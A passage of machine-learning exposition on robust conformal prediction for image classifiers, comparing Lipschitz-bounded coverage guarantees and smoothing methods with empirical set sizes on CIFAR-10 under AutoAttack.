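A user who wants small sets can keep the ordinary ones and bound how much coverage an attack could remove. The Lipschitz limit identifies labels that would stay in the set under every allowed attack. The share of fresh test images whose correct label is among them, with a correction for sampling error, gives a lower bound on coverage under attack. The images must be fresh because the cut-off was fitted to the calibration images. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* points out that the guarantees for ordinary sets from RSCP and from Zargarbashi and colleagues don't account for this. Their guarantees for the enlarged sets are unaffected.

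Prediction sets with proven guarantees are still much larger than those needed against known attacks. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network needed sets of about 2.5 labels for 90% coverage under AutoAttack, with a budget equivalent to an L2 distance of up to 1.7. The smoothing method needed 7.32 labels to protect against changes of 0.25 to the calibration images. The networks and threat models differ, and Liu and colleagues assumed that the defender knew the attack. Some of the extra labels protect against attacks that nobody has tried, and the rest are needed because the bound is loose.
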